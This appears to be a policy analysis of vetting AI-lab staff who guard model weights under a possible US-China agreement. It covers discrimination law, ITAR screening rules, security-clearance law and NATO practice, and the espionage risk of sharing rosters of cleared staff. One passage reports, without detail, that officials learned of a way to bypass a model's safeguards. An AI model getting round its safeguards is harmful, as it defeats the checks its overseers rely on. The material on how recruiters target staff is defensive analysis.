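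In 1986 Congress added some protection against discrimination by citizenship status. The U.S. Code's *Unfair immigration-related employment practices* (2020), usually cited as 8 U.S.C. 1324b, covers hiring, recruitment and dismissal. The Justice Department's *Understanding the Immigration and Nationality Act's Anti-Discrimination Provision* lists the people protected from citizenship discrimination: US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum, and recent permanent residents. Researchers on work visas are not on the list, but Title VII still protects them from national origin discrimination.

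Neither statute clearly covers a lab that hires people of any citizenship but reserves its custodian posts for Americans. The 1986 provision does not mention assignments within a company, and Title VII does not cover citizenship discrimination. An employee might still sue under Section 1981, a civil-rights statute from just after the Civil War that guarantees an equal right to make contracts. The Supreme Court expressed no view on Section 1981 in *Espinoza*, but lower courts have since applied it to discrimination against non-citizens.

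### Screening records as evidence

In two cases from 2023, companies got into legal trouble while trying to follow export controls, which restrict the release of certain technology to foreigners even inside the United States. Under these controls, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum count as "U.S. persons", just as citizens do. An employer may therefore need to ask about someone's citizenship or immigration status before giving them access to the technology.

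General Motors paid $365,000 to settle the first case. According to the Justice Department, the company required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport as a condition of employment, although its export check did not need one. It had also combined that check with the process for confirming that new employees may work in the country, and so demanded unnecessary documents from non-citizens. The settlement required the company to separate the two. The company erred in how it collected evidence, and an auditing state that insisted on seeing passports could push a lab into the same mistake.

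The case against SpaceX was more serious. In August 2023, the Justice Department alleged in *United States of America v. Space Exploration Technologies Corp* that the rocket company had excluded refugees and people with asylum from jobs for almost four years. Elon Musk, its chief executive, had written that US law required "at least a green card" to work there, but according to the complaint, the export rules contain no hiring restrictions. The department said in its announcement that the jobs at issue included baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

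Much of the evidence came from the company's own records, which investigators obtained after a court enforced their subpoena. Recruiters had a rejection code that combined "not authorized to work" with "ITAR ineligible", a reference to the US arms-export rules, and used it for applicants who had identified themselves as refugees or people with asylum. In one case a recruiter chose a neutral code about qualifications, but a manager recorded the real reason as "not U.S. citizen or green card". Of the company's more than 10,000 hires, one identified as having asylum and none as a refugee. The company hired that one person about four months after it learned of the investigation.

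No judge decided whether this was unlawful. SpaceX denied wrongdoing, and a federal court in Texas paused the case in November 2023 while the company challenged the administrative judge's authority. Axios' *DOJ moves to drop discrimination suit against Musk's SpaceX* (2025) reported that the department, under the new administration, moved to drop the case in February 2025. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOJ drops case against SpaceX for discriminatory hiring practices against immigrants* records that the judge dismissed it with prejudice on February 24, so the government cannot bring the same charges again. Enforcement depends on who runs the department, but employees can bring their own claims, and a lab cannot know which administration will be in office when someone finds its records.

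A foreign auditor would want the reason for each refusal and counts of who passed. A lab's lawyers would have to assume that anything it prepared for the auditor could later be used in an American lawsuit. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) advises employers to check status only for positions that involve controlled items, tell people why they are asking, and store the documents separately from proof of permission to work. Following this advice would partly address the problem, because a lab could show an auditor that it had done the checks without handing over a file that mixed them with hiring decisions.

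### Whether a foreign state's demand would excuse a lab

Title VII makes an exception for national security in 42 U.S.C. 2000e-2(g). An employer may refuse to hire, or may dismiss, someone who has not met a security requirement that applies to the job or the premises. The requirement must serve US national security, under a programme based on a US statute or a presidential executive order.

The Fifth Circuit's *Toy v. Holder* (2013) is one of the few appeals court decisions on what this means. Bobbi-Anne Toy, a contractor's employee at an FBI office in Texas, claimed that the FBI had revoked her access to its offices because she was a woman. The court interpreted "security program" broadly, as any set of regulations on national security, but required the program to be based on a specific statute or executive order. It found two such orders and ruled against Toy. The decision does not bind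 courts in California, but the statute's wording would make it hard for them to accept a program without such a statute or order.

A lab's private vetting scheme has no basis in an American statute or order. The White House memorandum of June 2026 doesn't provide one, because it only offers help to willing companies. A demand from Beijing would be weaker still, since it would also lack that basis and would serve China's security. Even a ratified treaty might not be enough by itself, because the exception does not mention treaties. Congress or the president would have to turn the treaty's vetting rules into an American programme, and could then argue that keeping the weights safe also protects the United States.

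Even then, the exception covers hiring and dismissal, and its text does not clearly extend to extra interviews or closer monitoring for staff of one national origin. If the government itself required such measures, employees could challenge them under the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and courts are very suspicious of official rules that classify people by national origin.

Title VII also has a defence for employers who would break foreign law by complying with it, but the defence covers only workplaces in the country whose law would be broken. An American lab could therefore rely on Chinese law at its Shanghai office, but not at its offices in California or London. The 1986 provision excuses citizenship discrimination that a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires. A ratified treaty might count as such a law, but a foreign ministry's request alone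 would not.

British law protects the 12 people in London more broadly, because the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality as well as ethnic and national origins. But section 192 of the Act permits proportionate measures to safeguard national security, and unlike Title VII it does not require them to be based on a government programme. A British court might also take a foreign state's concerns into account, since the House of Lords accepted in a 2001 deportation case that a threat to another country can indirectly endanger Britain's security. The lab would still need to explain why birthplace was a proportionate criterion when it could have asked about actual ties.

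The EU's Race Equality Directive (2000) prohibits discrimination by racial or ethnic origin but does not cover differences of treatment based on nationality. Free-movement law separately protects citizens of EU states who work in another member state. In 2017 the Court of Justice held that country of birth alone does not establish a person's ethnic origin, so screening by birthplace would not automatically breach the directive. Member states can provide broader protection. Ireland's employment equality law covers both nationality and national origin, so the eight people in Dublin could complain about screening on either ground. The directive allows for genuine occupational requirements but contains no general exception for security, including the security of another state.

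### The arms-export rules and Canadian law

The closest precedent for a government imposing staff-screening rules across borders is the US International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). These regulations control the export of US weapons technology and continue to apply after a foreign company has received it. Until 2011, a foreign company with a licence generally needed separate American approval before it could share the technology with an employee who held the nationality of a third country. The State Department considered country of birth as well as current citizenship, so a Canadian citizen born in Lebanon could need approval to work on a part that a colleague born in Toronto could handle without it.

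Canadian human-rights law forbids employers to treat people differently because of national or ethnic origin. A Canadian manufacturer therefore risked a complaint at home if it sorted its engineers by birthplace, and the loss of its American licence if it refused. In Quebec, Bell Helicopter's Canadian subsidiary settled a complaint over a Haitian-born Canadian who had lost an internship because of the American rules. Australian companies had the same problem, and several asked state tribunals for temporary exemptions from discrimination law. Some tribunals agreed, with conditions on how the companies could use the information.

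Canada's Supreme Court ruled on a related conflict in 2015. Bombardier, an aircraft maker that also trained pilots, had refused to train Javed Latif, a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan, because the US authorities had denied him security approval. A Quebec tribunal ordered the company to pay him damages. The Supreme Court sided with Bombardier because there was not enough evidence that the American refusal was connected to Latif's origin. It also warned that a company can be liable if it blindly carries out a foreign authority's discriminatory decision.

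The United States had not explained its refusal, and the resulting lack of evidence helped Bombardier win. A lab would face the same problem under a weights agreement that let the auditing state object to named employees. The employee could use the state's reasons in court if it gave any, but otherwise the lab would have to remove someone from their job without knowing why.

### The 2011 reform

The State Department changed the rule in May 2011, after a public consultation that drew 32 comments. Its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) reports that the overwhelming majority of commenters were unhappy with the existing system and cited conflicts with foreign human-rights laws and the burden of compliance. A large American aerospace company wanted to return to the pre-1999 rules, which required no additional licence for these employees. The department refused, for policy reasons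 it attributed to other parts of the government.

The new rule, 22 CFR 126.18, took effect that August. It lets an approved foreign company give unclassified defence technology to its regular employees without separate American approval for each nationality. The company must have effective procedures to prevent diversion, which means passing the technology to unauthorised people or countries. According to eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, it can meet this condition by requiring the employees to hold a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise, it must screen them itself and have them sign a non-disclosure agreement.

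A company that does its own screening has to look for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries such as China and Iran. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's agents or nationals, business relationships, a home or a salary there, and demonstrated allegiance. Under the rule, nationality does not by itself prohibit access. The State Department's guidance, *Implementation Considerations* (2011), includes a sample questionnaire with 17 questions, including ones about foreign passports, payments from abroad and relatives who work for foreign governments, but none about where the employee was born. A company can ask everyone the same questions and record the same kind of answers, which makes the records much safer to keep.

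Origin can still matter under the test. An engineer from Hangzhou who phones her parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals, while a colleague from Toronto probably does not. The department wrote in 2011 that it did not intend to deny access solely because of family contacts that posed no risk of diversion. But the current rule presumes a risk of diversion when an employee has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted countries, including China, unless the department decides otherwise.

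If an American lab used this test, Chinese-born staff could argue that it disadvantaged them more than others. Title VII allows a neutral practice with an unequal effect only if the employer proves that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The lab would have a strong case for testing people who can copy the weights but a weak one for testing its kitchen staff. Even if the lab proved its case, an employee could still win by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative that the lab refused to adopt. An executive order in April 2025 directed federal agencies to make cases about unequal effects a low priority, but it did not repeal the statute.

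One commenter urged the State Department to keep the old standard, citing three engineers, Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, who were prosecuted over military technology that went to China. The department replied that all three were naturalised US citizens, whom the rule would not have affected, and that they would have failed the substantive-contacts test anyway. But they would have failed it only if the screening had found the contacts, and people secretly working for a foreign government will lie on a questionnaire.

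The reform also kept a shortcut based on nationality. Employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland can receive the technology without the screening if they meet several other conditions. The substantive-contacts route is formally for companies whose domestic laws prevent them from using the shortcut. The United States thus accommodated foreign discrimination law but kept a nationality test wherever local law allowed one.

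### American access to foreign screening records

The most relevant part of 22 CFR 126.18 lets the US government see how private companies abroad vet named individuals, which is more than most people would expect a sovereign state to tolerate. A foreign company that screens its own staff must keep the records for five years, along with a security plan describing its procedures. It must give both to the State Department or its agents on request, for civil and criminal law enforcement. The sample non-disclosure agreement states that an employee's signed statement may go to the US government as well as the employee's own.

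The right is limited. According to the department's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the foreign company holds the records, and it needs to screen only people who will have access to the controlled technology and do not have a clearance, at any level, from their own government. When a company relies on clearances, the access clause does not give Washington that government's investigation files. Canada took a middle course by strengthening the security assessments that its own Controlled Goods Program requires for people who handle such technology, and the State Department agreed to accept them.

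Some commenters in 2011 worried that the record-keeping would conflict with local privacy laws. The department answered that only a government body would use the records, much as police forces exchange protected information across borders. The European Data Protection Board would not accept that answer today, because it does not treat a foreign authority's request as a legal basis for disclosure.

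It is unclear how often the United States has used this access. The State Department's *30-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* (2026), published in March, estimates that the record-keeping involves 10,000 respondents and takes each of them 10 hours, or 100,000 hours in all. These figures measure only paperwork, and the notice doesn't include the number of requests for records or the number of companies that refused. The department does punish failures to control staff access. In 2018 FLIR Systems, an American maker of thermal cameras, agreed to a $30 million settlement over violations that included unauthorised exports to employees with other nationalities. But that case doesn't show that American officials routinely read the vetting records of foreign companies, and the clause may work mainly as a threat.

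Several conditions made the clause acceptable to foreign companies and their governments. Many of the companies are in allied countries, whose governments want American weapons and already share secrets with Washington. In return for accepting the clause, the companies get a licence, without which they cannot use the technology at all. The new rule was also less intrusive than the old one, and it serves only to enforce rules on technology that came from the United States.

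Little of this applies between the United States and China. An American lab does not need a Chinese licence to train or run its own models, so China could not threaten to withdraw one. Few Americans would regard a Chinese inspector as a law-enforcement officer with a legitimate right to see a file in California. Under a treaty, each side could instead open some records in exchange for seeing the other's. This might be a fair trade for the governments, but the lab and its employees would bear most of the risk.

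### What origin-based screening would cost the labs

American labs could not easily do without foreign researchers. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in July 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. It also cites figures from MacroPolo, which tracks where AI researchers study and work. Of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, 38 per cent took their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier. About 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at US institutions.

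These figures cover published researchers, and many measure education rather than birthplace or citizenship. The labs do not publish comparable numbers for their own staff, so the share among people with access to weights could be quite different. Still, a rule that kept everyone from China away from frontier models would remove people the labs would struggle to replace, some of whom might go to Chinese competitors.

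The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 was broader still, and cut off even Anthropic's own foreign employees from Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but argued that the weakness was minor and that other public models had the same abilities. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

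The order's scope is not entirely clear. Anthropic referred to foreign nationals, a term that normally includes permanent residents. Just Security used the export-control term "foreign person", which excludes permanent residents and refugees. A lab that applied the broader term when the law required only the narrower one could repeat the mistake the government accused SpaceX of making.

*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions after a review of the security concerns. The decision applied only to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Just Security, citing The Information, adds that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees of US labs from frontier models altogether, but dropped the idea after the industry objected.

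Just Security recommends a system modelled on 22 CFR 126.18, with light checks for most employees and the closest scrutiny for those who could move a model's weights or disable its safeguards. This would not help every employee, because under the ordinary export rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as an export to that person's country. Some exceptions cover nationals of partner countries, but no comparable one covers Chinese nationals, so a lab must apply for a licence for each of them and keep them away from the controlled work while it waits. If the technology falls under ITAR, US policy is to refuse the licence. An American lab could therefore promise China that it judges its custodians by their conduct, and then have to exclude the Chinese citizens among them on its own government's orders.

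## Why states do not open security-clearance decisions to each other

Data-protection and discrimination law mostly limit what a lab can do with its own files. If the lab's 60 custodians had been cleared by the US government instead, China would need the evidence from that government, and governments often do not fully explain a clearance decision even to the applicant. Close allies trust each other enough to accept each other's clearances without seeing the files behind them, but the United States and China lack that trust.

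### What a clearance decision is in law

In the United States, the executive branch decides who may see classified information, and the courts rarely interfere. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base in Washington State that serviced nuclear-armed submarines. The Navy refused him a clearance because he had convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, had left two older gun convictions off his application, and had admitted to past drinking problems. Every job at the base was sensitive, so Egan lost his job.

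Egan appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. One of its officials ruled for him because the Navy had not listed its criteria or shown that it had weighed his circumstances fairly. The full board disagreed, an appeals court sided with Egan, and the Supreme Court then held that the board could not judge whether the Navy was right to refuse him a clearance. The board could check only whether the Navy had refused the clearance, whether the job required it, and whether Egan had received the procedure required by law.

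The Court reasoned that a clearance decision is a prediction about whether someone might one day give away secrets, perhaps under pressure. The decision may depend on circumstances unrelated to the applicant's conduct, such as having close relatives in a hostile country. The Court concluded that an "outside nonexpert body" cannot reasonably review such a prediction or decide how much risk is acceptable. An auditor from China's security services would have the expertise, but the US government would object for other reasons.

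President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (Federal Register, 1995) calls eligibility a "discretionary security decision" and requires officials to resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Under the order as issued, an applicant who is denied clearance gets a written explanation, can request the file, and can appeal to a panel that includes people from outside the security field. But the agency explains only as much as national security permits, and the agency head can withhold any of these steps by certifying that the step would reveal classified information. That certification is final. A foreign auditor who requested the complete file would therefore be seeking more access than the applicant is guaranteed.

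In 2024 a federal appeals court applied *Egan* to discrimination claims in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*. Lee had failed three polygraph tests at the FBI, then lost his clearance and his job. He argued that the FBI had revoked the clearance because of his race, national origin and protected speech. The court held that *Egan* barred it from reviewing these claims, although they rested on Title VII and the Constitution. Other appeals courts need not follow this ruling, but it shows that a government agency can be much less exposed to legal challenges over vetting than a private lab that screens its own staff.

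Congress could open these decisions to more scrutiny, since the Supreme Court said that judges hold back "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise". In *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a report for the Law Library of Congress, Fisher (2009) argues that the case was originally about what Congress intended in a statute. Officials often cite it to support much broader presidential powers. Because *Egan* limits American judges and tribunals rather than the president, little in it would prevent a president from showing clearance files to a foreign government, though the president would have to deal with the Privacy Act.

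### Public criteria and secret records

Most of the standards for granting a clearance are published online, where China can read them. The 13 US guidelines come from SEAD 4, a 2017 directive issued by the Director of National Intelligence. DCSA's *The Adjudicative Process*, a fact sheet from the US defence agency that handles many clearances, describes the aim as deciding whether a person is an acceptable security risk. In Britain, according to UK Security Vetting's *Vetting explained*, applicants may have to discuss their connections overseas, whether they can afford their spending, and any private matter that someone could use against them.

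Agencies check applicants against records that can include intelligence. US Executive Order 12968 lets officials use information from the investigation or "otherwise available to security officials". Most levels of British vetting include a search of the records of MI5, the domestic intelligence agency. Such records may contain informants' reports, intercepted messages or names supplied by a defector.

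Suppose the US government refuses a clearance to a candidate for a custodian post because an intercepted message shows that the candidate secretly met a Russian intelligence officer. The guideline on foreign influence is public, but a Chinese auditor could not tell whether the government had applied it correctly without seeing the message. Showing the auditor the message would reveal that the United States can read that officer's communications, and China might tell Russia.

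Clearances that the government grants are no easier to check. A favourable decision often means only that the agencies searched their records and found nothing serious. To judge how reassuring that is, the auditor would need to know how good the records are, and an intelligence agency has strong reason to hide that from a rival.

### How allies accept each other's clearances

Two governments that want to share secrets often start with a bilateral security agreement, in which each promises to protect the other's information and recognise its clearances. When someone has to visit a sensitive site in the other country, their employer files a visit request through official channels. Their government then provides a security assurance that the person holds the necessary clearance.

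NATO's security policy, C-M(2002)49, sets common rules for all members, and the *Directive on Personnel Security* (2020) sets out those that apply to people. If a Dutch official must attend a meeting with papers marked NATO SECRET, the Dutch authorities investigate the official, because each member is responsible for vetting its own nationals. They must use a questionnaire, verify the official's identity and citizenship, and search national security and criminal records. These enquiries cover at least the last five years, or the period since the official turned 18 if that is shorter. For COSMIC TOP SECRET, the highest level, investigators normally go back ten years and also look at finances, education and employment.

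The Dutch authorities then decide whether to grant the clearance. The directive lists 14 concerns, including contact with spies, serious debt, unexplained wealth and pressure through relatives, but it leaves the authorities a lot of discretion. They can still clear someone with debts or a vulnerable spouse, for example, if the person's loyalty and reliability are not otherwise in doubt.

Before the meeting, the Dutch authorities confirm the clearance on a one-page form or through a request for a visit. The confirmation goes directly between official bodies, and the official may carry it by hand only in exceptional circumstances. Very little of the vetting file travels with it:

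| What the other side receives | What the certifying government keeps |
|---|---|
| Name, date and place of birth, nationality | The questionnaire and the investigators' notes |
| The government that granted the clearance | What referees and other interviewees told the investigators |
| The highest level of information the person may see | Results from police and intelligence records |
| The expiry date, a contact at the issuing authority and any remarks | The reasons for the decision |
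| A notice if the clearance changes or ends | The reasons for the change |

The form has space for remarks, where a government could add a little more, but no section for the evidence or the reasoning.

Allies do exchange more sensitive information when one of them needs help with an investigation. If the Dutch official works at NATO and needs a clearance renewed, the Netherlands can ask the country that hosts the NATO body, and any other member where the official has lived, to search their records. The NATO employer also sends details of the official's security record. The Dutch authorities receive all this information but tell the employer only their decision.

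The United States can offer similar help to governments outside NATO. Executive Order 12968 allows American agencies to investigate someone in the United States for a foreign government's own vetting programme, if that person consents. China could in principle ask for checks on a custodian in Hangzhou who once studied in California. The checks would improve China's vetting without opening any Chinese file to the United States, but China would have to give the FBI the name of someone with access to its most valuable models.

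The NATO Office of Security also inspects how members protect NATO information. Under the directive, NATO bodies must periodically send it records of people who started work on an interim clearance or before their higher clearance came through, and of interpreters who saw secrets without the required clearance. These records help the office see how often NATO bodies make exceptions. The directive does not give the office access to members' investigation files, and only a person's own government can decide whether they keep their clearance. Even among allies, an inspector can therefore examine the system without learning whether the Dutch, for example, were right to trust a particular official.

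### Why this does not work between rivals

Allies have good reasons to take each other's assurances seriously. A government that clears people carelessly puts its own secrets at risk along with everyone else's, and its allies may stop sharing information with it. But relying on assurances can still fail badly. In 2009 an Estonian court jailed Herman Simm, a former senior defence official, for passing secrets to Russia. Simm had led the defence ministry's security department, where he helped protect NATO's classified information and oversaw clearances. Other NATO members could not easily have detected his spying from the confirmations Estonia sent them.

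NATO requires more than vetting when a person comes from a country outside the alliance. A member may give NATO secrets to such a person serving in its armed forces or government only if it would share similar secrets of its own with the person's country. The person must also have passed vetting as rigorous as a NATO citizen's, and the member must be able to punish them for mishandling the information. A Chinese citizen could pass the vetting and still fail the first condition, which depends on relations between governments.

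A weights agreement between the United States and China would face a more basic problem, because Executive Order 12968 requires people with clearances to have a personal history that indicates loyalty to the United States. China would want to know whether a custodian would keep the weights safe even if the US government secretly ordered a violation of the agreement. If Washington told a custodian to pass the weights to an ally that had no right to them, a custodian who fully deserved their clearance would be more likely to obey because of their loyalty. Washington could also place its own intelligence officers among the custodians and truthfully certify that they had clearances.

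The assurances would be more believable on the risk of theft. Neither the United States nor China wants Russia to steal an American lab's weights, so the United States has its own reasons to vet the custodians properly. It still might certify people too early if the lab had fallen behind schedule and Washington did not want to admit it. China could not tell from the 60 completed forms it received whether this had happened.

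Sharing clearance decisions could also help Beijing protect its agents, whom American vetting is partly meant to catch. Suppose one of the 60 custodians secretly works for Beijing. If Washington certifies that person, Beijing learns that the vetting has probably missed its agent. If Washington later revokes the clearance and tells Beijing, as NATO members must tell each other, Beijing can warn the agent to leave before an arrest and try to work out what gave the agent away. Washington could delay the notice during an investigation, but then China could never be sure that the assurances were up to date. The same would apply to an American agent in a Chinese lab.

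### What changes when a government vets lab staff

Calls are growing for the US government to play a larger part in AI security. The June 2026 memorandum offers willing labs help with vetting, although it is not publicly known whether agencies have started checking lab staff. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wants the government to help protect the most advanced AI data centres directly, including by screening personnel. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues more broadly that the government must treat lab security as a national security responsibility.

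Just Security suggests that labs adapt the SEAD 4 guidelines for their most sensitive roles, together with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting. A lab that did this would have sensible criteria but would still lack access to the government's intelligence records.

Suppose a lab vets a candidate for a custodian post by itself and finds large debts. It interviews the candidate, accepts that the money went on medical bills, and records its reasons in a note. A foreign auditor allowed to read the note could judge whether the explanation made sense. Now suppose a government agency does the checks and finds the same debts, along with an intercepted message in which a foreign intelligence officer discusses paying them. Under the arrangement that Just Security favours, the agency would keep the message and send the lab only a recommendation to refuse access.

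The lab then has almost nothing to show an auditor. The agency would almost certainly classify the message, and an employee who gave it to a Chinese inspector without authority could go to prison. An auditor could still confirm that every custodian had a favourable recommendation and that nobody with an unfavourable one had access. This would show that the lab followed the government's advice, but the auditor could not judge whether the advice was good.

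The lab could try to avoid this by also doing its own full vetting and keeping the two sets of records apart. An auditor could then read the lab's notes and see only the outcome of the government's check. But some candidates would pass every private check and still receive an unfavourable recommendation from the government, and anyone who saw both results could guess that it held secret information about them. To prevent this, the lab would have to withhold the files of at least some rejected candidates. Those files would be among the most useful to an auditor, because they would show what the government's checks had caught.

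If the British government vetted the 12 custodians in London, it might give Washington only security assurances. Washington would then have no British files to show China, even if it wanted to. UK Security Vetting notes that relatively few posts are now reserved for UK nationals, so the London group could include people from several countries. Ireland is not in NATO, so any government vetting of the eight people in Dublin would depend on what the United States and Ireland had agreed.

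It would be a bigger change if the government classified the weights and required full clearances. Executive Order 12968, in its 1995 form, reserves ordinary eligibility for US citizens but allows limited access for foreigners with special expertise. An agency can grant this access only for a specific project and only at a level of secrecy that the United States would share with the person's country. Investigators must also be able to check the previous ten years of the person's life. A Canadian researcher might qualify, but a Chinese researcher would have almost no chance. Under the reasoning in *Jason Lee v. Merrick Garland*, someone who lost a clearance might also be unable to sue for discrimination over it. That would reduce the lab's legal risk, but outsiders would lose the evidence that a trial might have produced.

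Labs still have good reason to accept the government's help, because keeping spies out matters more than keeping good records of the ones who got in, and both states benefit if fewer weights are stolen. But a treaty that credited a lab only for what foreign auditors could see might push it towards weaker private vetting.

### Sovereignty as a choice

One objection to the sovereignty argument is that states often give up control when they get enough in return. Under a 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors were stationed outside one at Magna in Utah. Few sites were more sensitive, and the two governments had spent decades preparing for war with each other. NATO members have accepted binding standards for vetting their own officials, and foreign companies let the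 United States see staff-screening records in exchange for weapons technology. Nuclear and aviation inspections also cover staff vetting. If governments saw stolen model weights as a comparable danger, they might accept similar intrusion.

This argument is convincing as far as the law goes, since both governments can change their own rules on clearances. When a government calls clearance decisions a sovereign matter, it states who has the power to open them but does not explain why they should stay closed.

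The better reason is that clearance files can expose intelligence sources. Inspectors at Votkinsk could check whether a banned missile was leaving the factory without learning how the Soviet Union caught American spies. A full clearance file might contain that kind of information, and an informant could be killed if the wrong government learned their name. The auditing state would also learn less than the missile inspectors did, because they could measure a missile, while it could only form an opinion about someone's trustworthiness.

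Sharing the procedural parts of a clearance would do much less harm. The date of an investigation, the kinds of checks completed and the level of access approved seldom reveal an intelligence source. Two governments could let auditors check roughly what the Merit Systems Protection Board could check in Egan's case, which was whether the agency had made a clearance decision, whether the post required a clearance and whether officials had followed the right steps. The auditors would then have a fair chance of catching a lab that had given someone access without vetting. But to check this for each of the 60 custodians, they would need to match the records to real people, and the simplest way is to give them the names.

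## How a list of cleared staff helps foreign recruiters

A foreign intelligence service that wants to steal model weights must first find out who can reach them, and it can get those names from a roster of cleared staff. Sharing a roster is therefore risky even though, unlike a vetting file, it contains no medical history, debts or interview notes. If the service also had the vetting files, they would help it decide whom to approach and what to offer.

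### The value of the names

Suppose the American lab with 60 custodians has 3,000 employees. A recruiter who picks an employee at random has a 2 per cent chance of finding one of the 60. With the roster, the recruiter can ignore the other 2,940, which cuts the search fifty-fold.

A shorter search is also safer for the recruiter, because anyone they contact might report the approach. Suppose, for illustration, that one employee in 20 would agree to help, and that one approach in 100 leads to a report that exposes the operation. Without the roster, the recruiter would need about 1,000 approaches, on average, to recruit one custodian, and exposure would be almost certain. The roster would cut that to 20 approaches, with about an 18 per cent risk of exposure.

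If the lab followed the SL5 draft's two-person rule, the recruiter would need a second insider, and the list would help find one. An intelligence service that already had an agent among the custodians would gain much less from the list, because the agent could name most of the others.

### What recruiters can already find

Recruiters can identify many lab employees from public sources. Labs publish long lists of contributors to their models, researchers sign papers, and most people in the industry have a LinkedIn profile. Suppose a recruiter uses these sources to list 300 employees who probably work close to the weights, and the list includes 40 of the 60 custodians. About one in every seven or eight people on it is then a custodian, so the official roster shortens the search for these 40 only about sevenfold.

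The other 20 custodians are hidden among the remaining 2,700 employees, of whom only one in 135 can reach the weights. The roster helps a recruiter find these 20 far more than the fifty-fold figure suggests. They probably administer storage systems, manage encryption keys, repair servers or approve requests for access. Few of them sign research papers, and a profile that describes someone as an infrastructure engineer doesn't show which systems they can open. Contractors may list a different employer. Some of the lab's most famous researchers, on the other hand, may have no way to copy the weights.

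A case at Twitter shows that a job title can be a poor guide to what an employee can access. The FBI complaint sworn by Wu (2019) accused two former employees, among others, of acting as agents of Saudi Arabia. One was an engineer who helped keep the service running. According to the complaint, he opened the data of more than 6,000 accounts without a work reason. He left for Saudi Arabia before the FBI could arrest him, so no court has tested the charges against him. In 2022 a jury convicted the other former employee, who had managed media partnerships.

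### What the vetting file adds

A vetting file would tell the recruiter much more about each custodian:

| What the record shows | How a recruiter could use it | How hard it is to learn otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Name and employer | Find the person online and at home | Easy for most staff |
| Level of access | Ignore everyone who cannot reach the weights | Hard, especially for technical support staff |
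| Debts | Offer the right amount at the right time | Partly available from court records and data brokers |
| Relatives abroad | Make promises or threats through the family | Easy for the government of the country where they live, once it has the employee's name |
| Past misconduct or addiction | Blackmail the person, or pretend to sympathise | Hard |
| Referees and former partners | Question people who know the target well | Takes time and may alert the target |
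| Travel plans | Arrange a meeting outside the host state | Hard to learn in advance |

If six of the 60 custodians have serious debts, the recruiter can start with those six instead of searching among all 3,000 employees. The recruiter also knows what to offer before the first conversation.

The file is of limited use for blackmail because an employee who has told the lab about an old conviction has little reason to fear the lab finding out. This is partly why vetting officers want applicants to disclose everything. But a recruiter could still threaten to tell the employee's spouse or parents, who may not know. The file also shows which weaknesses the lab has accepted, and a recruiter might guess that these would attract less attention.

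Relatives abroad are a particular problem if China is the auditing state. Chinese officials could use their own records to find the parents of an engineer born in Hangzhou, so they might need only the engineer's name from a roster. American labs employ many researchers from China, while Chinese labs probably have far fewer people with close family in the United States. China would therefore probably gain more from an exchange of lists, even if both lists gave the same kinds of information.

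### Recruitment over LinkedIn

Intelligence services already put a lot of effort into searching online for people with sensitive access. In April 2021 MI5 said that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British nationals over five years. In October 2023 its head, Ken McCallum, said that Chinese spies alone had covertly approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. MI5 did not publish how many of these approaches succeeded. A service that contacts this many people evidently accepts a high failure rate, and a list of cleared staff would let it be much more selective.

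In November 2025 MI5 warned members of Parliament about two LinkedIn profiles, in the names of Amanda Qiu and Shirly Shen. It said that China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, was using them to pose as headhunters and contact people in and around Westminster. The government said the targets included parliamentary staff, economists and think-tank employees. China called the accusation a fabrication.

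The US case against Jun Wei Yeo, a Singaporean also known as Dickson Yeo, shows what such recruiters look for. Yeo pleaded guilty in 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison. He had set up a fake consulting company and advertised jobs online. More than 400 people sent him CVs, and he said about 90 per cent were US military or government personnel with security clearances.

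Yeo's Chinese handlers told him to find out whether his targets disliked their work, had money troubles or had children to support. One man who worked on the F-35B fighter for the US Air Force confided that he was short of money, and Yeo got him to write a paid report on the aircraft. Yeo had to win people's trust before they told him about their debts, which a vetting file would have shown him at the outset.

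Foreign recruiters may take risks to collect even simple lists of names. In 2025 prosecutors charged two Chinese nationals with working for the Ministry of State Security, according to the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Charges Two Individuals With Acting As Agents Of The PRC*. The FBI alleges that one of them photographed a noticeboard at a US Navy recruiting office in California. The board showed the names and hometowns of new recruits, many of whom had given China as their hometown.

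### The 2015 theft from the Office of Personnel Management

China may already hold vetting files on some lab employees. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which then ran most of the government's background investigations, announced that hackers had stolen the investigation records of 21.5 million people. About 19.7 million of them had applied for an investigation, and most of the other 1.8 million were their spouses or partners. The stolen records included completed questionnaires, some notes from interviews and the fingerprints of 5.6 million people. In a separate theft, the hackers took personnel records on 4.2 million current and former federal employees.

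American officials blame China. The Chinese government denied responsibility, and its state news agency later described the theft as an ordinary crime for which the police had made arrests.

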